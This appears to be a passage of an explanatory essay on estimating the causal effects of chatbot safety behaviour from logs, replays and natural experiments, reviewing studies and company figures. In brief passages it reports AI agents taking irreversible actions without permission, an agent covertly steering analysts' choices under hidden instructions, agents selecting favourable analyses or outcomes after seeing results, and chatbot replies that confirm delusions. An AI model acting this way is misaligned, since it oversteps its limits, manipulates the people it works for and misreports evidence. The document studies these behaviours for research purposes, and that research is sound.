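Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) point out in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that chatbots choose their words partly at random, so ordinary use constantly produces what they call "micro experiments". To use them, a company must also log, for each exchange, another reply the model could have given and how probable that reply was compared with the one the user saw. If only one of the two replies contains a correction, chance decided whether the user got it, so the analyst doesn't need to record or adjust for anything about the user.

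Generating a second reply doubles the compute, but a company can generate second replies later for a sample of conversations. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the company can estimate the propensity from regenerated replies. The resulting estimate is the effect of corrections as the model writes them, including their length and tone.

This doesn't make rare corrections more common. With one extra reply per conversation, the constructed log would yield about 1,600 useful pairs from high-risk users but only 190 from routine ones, and the user saw the correction in half of those. A simple comparison across all the pairs gives the overlap-weighted effect, a fall of 9.0 points.

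Staggered updates provide a different kind of evidence. If some users get a new version earlier than others, an analyst can compare the changes in the two groups:

$$\hat\tau=(\bar Y_{\text{early, after}}-\bar Y_{\text{early, before}})-(\bar Y_{\text{late, after}}-\bar Y_{\text{late, before}}).$$

Suppose harm falls from 3.8% to 3.0% among users who get the update and from 3.7% to 3.5% among users still waiting for it. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second fall from the first, so the estimated effect is a fall of 0.6 percentage points. The method allows the groups to differ from the start but assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the update.

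The petition website Change.org created a natural experiment when it gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that the tool changed the petitions people wrote but not what the petitions achieved. The researchers registered the analysis in advance and measured the effect of access to the tool rather than its use, since people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Because Australia was the only comparison country, anything else that affected Australian petitions in those weeks could distort the main estimate, although a second method gave consistent results.

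Users can also get around a change. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that the productivity of software developers in Italy fell 8.7% immediately after the country blocked ChatGPT. Some developers probably kept using ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which would make this estimate too small. If 30% did so, productivity among those who lost access would have fallen by about 12.4%.

A release that reaches everyone at once is harder to study. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared developers at one company who used AI with those who didn't, after each of three Claude releases. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a made-up release date in a month without a launch. None of the three estimated effects was significant, and they differed in sign. By the last release, only 36 developers still had a month without AI, which left few people to compare against.

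The evidence is weaker still when a study has no comparison group. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) examined how reviews of the Character.AI app varied between versions but did not follow individual users. An unpopular update may prompt reviews from annoyed users who would otherwise have written nothing, so a drop in ratings doesn't show how much the average user's opinion changed.

Classifier thresholds allow a comparison known as regression discontinuity. If a warning appears at a score of 0.8, users at 0.79 and 0.81 should be nearly alike except for the warning. With $S$ for the score and $c$ for the threshold, the estimate is

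$$\tau_c=\lim_{s\downarrow c}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s]-\lim_{s\uparrow c}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s].$$

The method assumes that without the warning, the rate of harm would change smoothly with the score. It can therefore handle rules that leave no overlap, but it gives the effect only for users near the threshold. If some users above the threshold don't get the warning, the analyst divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the share of users warned, as *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (2025) explains. This gives the effect on the users whose treatment the threshold changed.

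The social network X publishes Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts, only if their helpfulness score exceeds 0.4. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) compared users whose first note scored just above this threshold with users whose first note scored just below it, to find out whether publication keeps people contributing.

Chat classifiers often score every turn, so an analyst might label each conversation with its highest score, which determines whether a warning ever appeared. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) shows that this generally fails if warnings change later scores. Suppose two users reach 0.81 and see a warning. One calms down, and the highest score stays at 0.81. The other becomes angry and reaches 0.95, which is too high for the group just above the threshold. That group then contains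 too many people who calmed down. A larger log doesn't reduce the bias, and the usual check for a sudden jump in the number of cases at the threshold may not detect it. Using a score from before any warning avoids the problem.

The most convenient natural experiment occurs when a company sends users to different model versions at random, for instance to balance server load. Comparing the versions is then as good as a randomized trial. To isolate the effect of corrections, we must also assume that the version affects harm only through how often it corrects people. Suppose one version corrects 20% of high-risk users and another corrects 50%, and that 38% of the first version's high-risk users come to harm, compared with 35% of the second's. If the assumption holds, dividing the 3-point fall in harm by the 30-point difference in corrections gives the true effect of a correction, a 10-point reduction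 in harm. But if the second version is also more sympathetic, and this alone lowers harm by another 1.5 points, the total fall is 4.5 points and the same calculation gives 15. Routing based on signs of distress, which OpenAI planned in 2025, isn't random, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

### Replayed and simulated conversations

In a replay, a company starts from a logged moment, changes one thing and runs the system again. It can regenerate a single reply this way. If the agent works in software, the company can copy the whole environment and try a different action in each copy. Continuing a conversation beyond the next reply, however, requires a stand-in for the user.

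In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), people solved a board-game puzzle with an AI assistant and then similar puzzles alone. In Othello, those who more often reasoned aloud to the assistant did better alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.36), while those who more often asked for the answer did worse. These correlations may reflect what kind of person reasons aloud, rather than an effect of reasoning aloud.

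To test how users' wording affects the assistant's replies, the researchers changed one feature of real messages and kept the history, the board and the assistant the same. Turning a question about the next move into one about the last move raised the share of replies that described the board from 16% to 94%. Turning "is this a good move?" into a request for the best move raised the share of direct answers from 46% to 94%. The effects had the same direction in all four models tested. This establishes that wording changes the next reply, and the researchers limit their causal claim to that effect because they did not show that a different reply would have made anyone better at Othello.

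They had first tried to simulate the participants entirely, using language models that played the games and talked to the assistant, with examples of real messages to imitate. By one measure, the models' style was almost indistinguishable from real people's. But when real participants reasoned aloud, the odds that the assistant gave them the answer fell by more than half, while in the simulations those odds more than doubled. Realistic wording therefore doesn't guarantee that a simulated user will produce realistic conversations.

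*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used replay in a mental-health audit called SIM-VAIL. A language model played users with conditions such as depression or psychosis in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and another model scored each reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful). In 482 conversations, the researchers went back to the first reply that scored at least 7 and continued the conversation twice, once from the original reply and once from a calmer version. Over the next five turns, replies that followed the calmer version scored about 0.4 points lower on average than those that followed the original, with no significant sign that the difference was fading.

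This is good evidence that one bad reply makes later bad replies somewhat more likely, but not that the calmer reply would have helped a patient. The simulated user was instructed to keep looking for a safety failure, and there was no real person whose condition could change. Clinicians rated 80% of the exchanges as broadly plausible or genuine, but they were judging how the messages read, which doesn't show how people with psychosis respond to a calmer chatbot. The audit also used the chatbots' programming interfaces, without the banners, memory and routing of the consumer products.

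Trying every action once doesn't reliably show which is best, even in software, where no person has to react. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, copied ToolSandbox at 1,036 decision points and tried each available type of action, such as asking the user, searching or making an irreversible change. This produced 3,115 outcomes, each from a single run. When they repeated the process, the best action changed at 345 of the 725 decision points they could compare. A single replay of an action is therefore one noisy draw of that action's potential outcome, so estimating the average takes many replays.

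The researchers then trained a controller to choose actions for the agent. When it intervened at 93% of decision points, the agent's score fell by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a rule that made it stop early, it intervened at 23% and the score rose by 0.034. One likely reason for the fall is that each replay had measured a blip (the effect of one intervention followed by the agent's normal behaviour), not the policy gain from a long series of interventions. The agent also took irreversible actions without permission more often in every evaluation that reported them, so a higher score did not show that the agent was safer.

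Replay works best for questions about the assistant. Regenerating replies might show that a new system prompt raises the rate of correction among high-risk users from 20% to 60%, but it can't show how many of those users would then stop taking their medicine. If a trial has shown that each correction lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, an analyst can combine the two results and predict a 4-point fall in harm, provided the new corrections work as well as the old ones. Even real transcripts can mislead about behaviour, as the Reddit experiment by Foote and colleagues showed, and simulated transcripts are further removed from what people actually do.

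### How estimates without experiments compare with experiments

The best way to test a non-experimental method is to use it where an experiment has also been run. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) did this at Meta in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*. They trained a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether a user would return within six hours, then used it to score the replies of new versions of an assistant. They compared these scores with the results of 27 randomized experiments on real users, which provided 489 pairwise comparisons between versions.

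The main test used 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the researchers had fixed their method. They measured success with F1, which combines how often the method's calls were right with the share of real effects it found. The classifier's raw score had an F1 of 34.3% and pointed in the wrong direction 31 times. Combining the score with a few other facts known in advance raised F1 to 81.1%, with no errors in direction.

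| Comparison | Number | F1, raw score | F1, composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of different capability tiers | 35 | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| Models of the same tier | 78 | 63.0% | 66.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from comparisons between models of different tiers. The composite included each model's tier, and when the researchers left tier out in an earlier batch, the wrong calls came back. A company that changes how often its assistant corrects people would usually be comparing versions of the same tier, where the composite had no clear advantage. In same-tier comparisons, it predicted 42 effects, 17 of which the experiment didn't confirm, and it missed 8 of the 33 effects that the experiment found. That may be accurate enough for deciding which changes to test first, which is the use the researchers recommend.

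Even a method with a perfect score would have predicted only engagement. A suggestion to take a break succeeds when the user leaves, so a method trained to predict whether users return could count it as a failure.

The largest comparison concerns advertising. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, took 663 randomized experiments on Facebook and asked whether an analyst without the control groups could have found the same effects. They compared people who saw an ad with people who were eligible but didn't see it, adjusting for more than 5,000 facts about each user. One method was double machine learning, which is closely related to the cross-fitted doubly robust estimator. The other grouped people with similar propensities. The median estimates of how much an ad increased each outcome were these:

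| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than the simpler method but still overstated the effect on final steps almost fivefold. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the models. Facebook chooses ads through auctions that use constantly changing information, and it doesn't normally keep that information for each auction. The 5,000 facts therefore left out some of the information that determined who saw the ad.

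An assistant's replies could be easier to study than ads, because a company can save everything the model received. An outside researcher with bare transcripts, or a company that doesn't log its classifier scores, is in a position closer to that of the Facebook analysts. The error would probably be in the opposite direction, since ad systems pick people who are already likely to buy, while assistants intervene with people who are already at risk. A company can measure its own error by randomizing corrections in a small share of conversations and comparing the resulting effect with its log-based estimate for the same kinds of user.

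## What logs can support in claims about assistant safety

Companies already cite logs when they describe how safe their assistants are. Their claims fall into four types, which need different evidence:

| Type of claim | Version for the constructed example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The assistant corrects 20% of high-risk users. | A representative sample of conversations, and labels with known error rates |
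| Benefit | Correction lowers harm among high-risk users. | User outcomes, comparable users without a correction, and no missing confounder |
| No harm | Correction does not raise harm among routine users. | A tolerated increase that the analyst fixes beforehand, and enough corrected users to rule out a larger one |
| New policy | Correcting every high-risk user will reduce harm. | The effect on users whom the new policy would treat differently, and reason to expect similar users and wording |

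Logs are best suited to claims about how the assistant behaves, which involve no causal comparison. From the 95 corrections in 95,000 routine conversations, we can estimate that the assistant corrects users in 0.08% to 0.12% of such conversations. But we can't tell from the same data whether correcting these users helps them.

A company can correctly measure a benefit and still be wrong about the effect of a new policy if people then use the assistant for different tasks. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-week experiment with a coding agent. The experiment might cover only routine debugging, but after the launch people might also use the agent to move code between systems. Analysts can give more weight to tasks that were uncommon in the experiment, but they can't estimate the effect on tasks that never occurred in it. Similarly, a log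 of corrections about medicines provides little evidence about the effect of correcting legal mistakes.

### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported large improvements in three areas:

| Area | Weekly users with possible signs | Fall in non-compliant replies, production traffic | Compliant replies on a hard test, before and after | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
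|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.07% (psychosis or mania) | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

OpenAI counted a reply as non-compliant if it fell short in any way of the behaviour it wants from the model. The 65% for mental health refers to "challenging conversations" and, according to a footnote, compares the new model with the version of GPT-5 released on August 15. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, so their 39% can't be used to check the 65%. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that error rates on them don't represent ordinary use.

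These are fairly good claims about behaviour, since three different measures improved. But OpenAI published no absolute rates for production traffic, so a 65% fall could mean that non-compliant replies went from 10% to 3.5% of these conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%. If OpenAI compared traffic before and after the update, a change in the conversations could also explain part of the fall. Running both versions on the same messages would rule this out.

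These conversations are rare, which adds to the uncertainty. Only about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and detecting a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false alarms. Clinicians also disagreed to some extent about which replies were desirable, agreeing with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

None of the figures measures what happened to users. Suppose non-compliant replies did fall from 10% to 3.5%. Users' average risk of harm would have fallen by 0.65 percentage points if a compliant reply lowers that risk by 10 points, but not at all if it makes no difference. OpenAI would need outcomes for comparable users who received different replies to tell which is the case.

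In May 2026, OpenAI reported further gains from the update that introduced safety summaries. Within long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the risk emerged across several conversations, they improved by 39% and 52%, respectively. All four figures come from internal tests with conversations that imitate high-risk situations, not from production traffic. They also lack baseline rates, so a relative improvement of 50% could be a rise from 20% to 30%, which leaves most replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%.

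OpenAI also claimed that the summaries did not noticeably worsen ordinary chats. It based this on internal tests in which users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. Without the number of comparisons, readers can't tell how large a decline the tests could have missed.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which an assistant might weaken a user's own judgment. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude's website from one week in December 2025. A smaller model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". Anthropic published these rates for the severe level:

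- reality distortion, such as confirming a delusion, in about 1 in 1,300 conversations;
- value judgment distortion, where the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, in about 1 in 2,100;
- action distortion, where the user hands over many personal decisions, in about 1 in 6,000.

Sampling error is small in a sample this large, so labelling error matters more. Sharma and colleagues' main check counted a rating as successful if it was within one level of a human's, so a moderate case labelled severe would still pass. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, so even a small share of these errors could inflate the severe rate. The researchers advise against treating the rates as precise.

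They use the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a user really values or does next. They also searched for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found such signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%. They consider these figures likely lower bounds, since many people who regret following advice never come back to mention it. The lower-bound claim is plausible, but it assumes that the classifier rarely mistook enthusiasm for a changed belief.

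Users' ratings from a separate collection of conversations show why satisfaction is a poor measure of benefit. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgment, but above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

In the same collection, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues state that their data can't support attributing the rise to any model version. Rates increased even within risky topics, so more conversations about those topics can't fully explain the rise. But different people may have begun to leave ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. The increase also took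 several months, rather than happening all at once when the models were released.

The study therefore supports claims about how often certain patterns occur, but not about how much Claude changed anyone's beliefs. Many users sought confirmation of what they already suspected, and some might have become just as convinced without an assistant. Anthropic lists randomized trials, interviews and studies across several conversations as next steps.

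### When no harm appears in the log

Suppose that none of the 95 corrected routine users in the log comes to harm. A company might then announce that it had found no evidence of harm from correcting these users. If the true rate of harm after correction is $p$, the chance of seeing no harmful outcome among $n$ users is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still gives this result a 5% chance is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

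For $n=95$ this is 3.1%, which is above the 2% among uncorrected routine users. (The 3.8% limit given earlier is higher because it is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.) The log therefore does not rule out that correction raises the rate of harm by more than half.

A quick approximation is $3/n$, the "rule of three" that Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized in medicine in 1983. By this rule, a company needs about 300,000 corrected users without a single case to put the rate of some severe outcome below 1 in 100,000, which makes rare disasters hard to rule out.

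The chance of seeing no harmful outcome among the 95 users is 39% if correction halves the rate of harm from 2% to 1%, 15% if it has no effect, and about 6% if it raises the rate to 3%. The result is therefore weak evidence that correction reduces harm.

The limit also assumes that the log captures every harmful outcome. If half of the users who decide to stop their medicine close the window without mentioning it, the log is compatible with a rate of up to 6.2%.

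A better way to support a no-harm claim is to specify how large an increase would be acceptable and then try to rule out anything larger. With no harmful outcomes, the log rules out an increase of more than about 1.1 points among routine users. To show that correction doesn't raise harm at all, the company would need a limit below 2%. If the true rate is 1%, it would need about 1,000 corrected routine users to have an 80% chance of getting a limit that low. The same reasoning applies to differences that are not statistically significant, such as those in the Reddit experiment by Foote and colleagues, where the intervals allowed for an increase of about 8 points in the chance of another removal.

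### How the analyst's choices affect the result

An analyst could report from the constructed log that harm fell by between 1.45 and 10 points, depending on the method. Analysts increasingly choose their methods with help from an AI agent. In a 2026 trial described in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to analyse data with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The practitioners had to estimate how an advisory programme affected farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending the programme. The analysis included four decisions, each with two defensible options, such as different measures of productivity. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it.

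Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so we would expect this result if the agent settled 72% of the decisions and participants made the rest independently of it. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. When participants later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent.

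The trial involved one fictional task of about an hour, and analysts might resist more when their own company's product is at stake. But the participants were specialists, and if an agent suggested overlap weighting for the constructed log, many analysts would probably report a 9-point fall and sincerely say they chose the method themselves.

Reviewers may not notice a selective analysis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and question but opposing beliefs, for instance about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one. The two sides reached systematically different conclusions, but an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports. Panels of human experts reviewed a sample of 40 reports, and a majority of the panel accepted 78% of them. Each analysis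 cost about $1.68, so a company could easily run hundreds and publish the most favorable one.

Newer agents may be harder to steer. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) prompted agents towards opposite views on the immigration question, and 13 of 20 runs on one side and 11 of 20 on the other led with the same analysis. But an agent had first arrived at that analysis by estimating the effect on six outcomes and picking the one with the clearest negative result. It therefore chose the outcome after seeing the results, even if its assigned opinion had little influence.

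Analysts can preregister a study by publishing their plan before they see the results. The plan should fix the method, the outcome, the adjustment variables and the rule for reaching a verdict. The rule matters because, in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a prompt that encouraged confirmation barely changed an agent's estimates but reversed its verdicts. If a language model labels the conversations, the plan should also name the model and its prompt. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that researchers can easily vary such settings until a desired pattern appears.

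The timing of an analysis plan is harder to verify for logs than for trials, because the company may have looked at the outcomes before registering the plan. It can instead register a plan for next month's conversations. Researchers don't always register trial plans in time either. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started.

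A preregistered plan also leaves some choices open. Miao and colleagues fixed the quantity that all agents had to estimate and still found a gap between the two sides. They propose reporting an "m-value", the share of plausible analyses that would give a result at least as extreme as the published one. The m-value can expose an unusual choice, but it can't expose an error that all the analyses share, such as a missing confounder. Preregistration can't fix such an error.

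A standard procedure can catch some errors that are hard to see in a polished report. Netflix researchers gave a language model a plan for estimating how a new kind of entertainment affects whether subscribers stay (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026, *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*). Without a required procedure, the model ran a plausible regression. When the workflow required overlap checks, trimming and a doubly robust estimator, the same model produced an estimate a quarter as large. The checks showed that most subscribers had almost no chance of trying the new entertainment. Part of the difference may arise because trimming left a narrower group, and nobody knows the true effect.

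### Outside access to logs

Outsiders usually have to accept a company's analysis or use public collections of conversations. In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organization METR design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but the teams were otherwise free to publish unwelcome findings.

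The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. Because nobody could read the conversations, wrong categories were hard to catch. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, but some that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's own traffic.

Independent researchers can use logs to check claims about an assistant's behaviour, and the pilot was a real advance on having no access. Logs provide much less support for claims about the effects of that behaviour. The Oxford team, for example, found that Claude's refusals and disagreements tended to occur in the same conversations as pushback from users. Users may push back because Claude disagrees, or Claude may disagree more with people who are already argumentative.

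For the constructed example, an outside analyst could calculate every effect from eight numbers: the counts of harmed and unharmed users, with and without correction, in high-risk and routine conversations. A company could publish these counts without revealing any text. However, companies often have to withhold very small counts under privacy rules, and the most important count here is about one person. The analyst would also need to check the labels and find out what else affected the assistant's decisions. An auditor working inside the company could do both without taking any conversations out of it.

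### Laws that require counts

California's Senate Bill 243, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), regulates chatbots that can meet users' social needs. From July 1, 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The report may include only this information, and the office will post data from it online.

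If an operator reports 10,000 referrals one year and 20,000 the next, it may have gained users, lowered its threshold for making referrals or become better at recognizing distress. Its chatbot may also have made more people feel worse. The public can't tell these explanations apart because the law doesn't require operators to report how many users they have, how many were in crisis or what happened after a referral. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the annual report doesn't include those measurements.

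According to an analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier version would also have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to undergo regular independent audits. The count of detections would have let the public estimate how often a detected crisis led to a referral. That rate measures behaviour, so to learn whether referrals help, the state would need outcomes for users who received a referral and for comparable users who didn't.

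Asking only for counts is reasonable because they are easy to collect and reveal little about individuals, whereas following people after a suicidal crisis raises serious privacy problems. But a rising count is not evidence that lives were saved.

### Acting on incomplete evidence

Companies often have to decide before anyone has run a good trial, and keeping the current policy can also harm people. In the constructed example, leaving 4,000 high-risk users uncorrected leads to 400 harmful outcomes that correction would have prevented. Suppose the company thinks there is a 70% chance that correction lowers harm by 10 points, which is the log's estimate, and a 30% chance that hidden confounding conceals a 5-point increase. Correcting all 4,000 would then prevent 220 harmful outcomes on average. Even at a 40% chance that the log's estimate is right, correcting them would still be better on average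 than waiting.

Chou and colleagues take a similar view in the roundtable paper. They describe an "evidence ladder" that runs from simulations through pilots and live experiments to long-term comparisons, and argue that not every decision needs every step. They also note that a rare but damaging failure can block a launch. A few clear, severe failures in a log may therefore justify switching a feature off, although the absence of such failures can't establish that the feature is safe.

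One objection is that the probabilities in such a calculation are guesses, and bad log evidence can make people confident in a wrong answer, as the raw comparison in the constructed example would. Another is that once the company starts correcting all high-risk users at once, new logs will contain no uncorrected high-risk users for comparison, so a mistake could go unnoticed for years.

These objections are strongest against an immediate change for everyone. The company could instead start corrections for a random half of the users who don't yet receive them, which would help many of those users and leave the other half as a comparison group. If delaying corrections for the other half seems unacceptable, the company can act on the log alone, but it should then describe the change as a precaution, not a proven way to reduce harm.

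### A model claim

The company could word its claim as follows if it had chosen the method in advance and no corrected routine user in its log came to harm. A real claim would also give the dates, the model version and the diagnostics described earlier.

> The assistant corrected 1,000 of 5,000 high-risk users who had a mistaken belief about a medicine. Of these, 30% later said they would act on the belief, compared with 40% of the users it did not correct. We estimate that correction lowers this rate by 10 percentage points (95% interval 6.8 to 13.2). This assumes that our risk mark captures everything that affected both the assistant's decision to correct and the outcome. In the worst case, missing information that changes the odds of correction by a factor of 4/3 could account for the whole benefit. If the assistant corrected all high-risk users in the same way, we would expect about 400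 fewer such statements per 100,000 conversations (270 to 530). None of the 95 routine users it corrected said they would act on the belief, which is compatible with a rate of up to 3.1%. The rate among uncorrected routine users was 2%, so we do not claim that correcting routine users is helpful or harmless. We did not measure whether anyone stopped taking their medicine.
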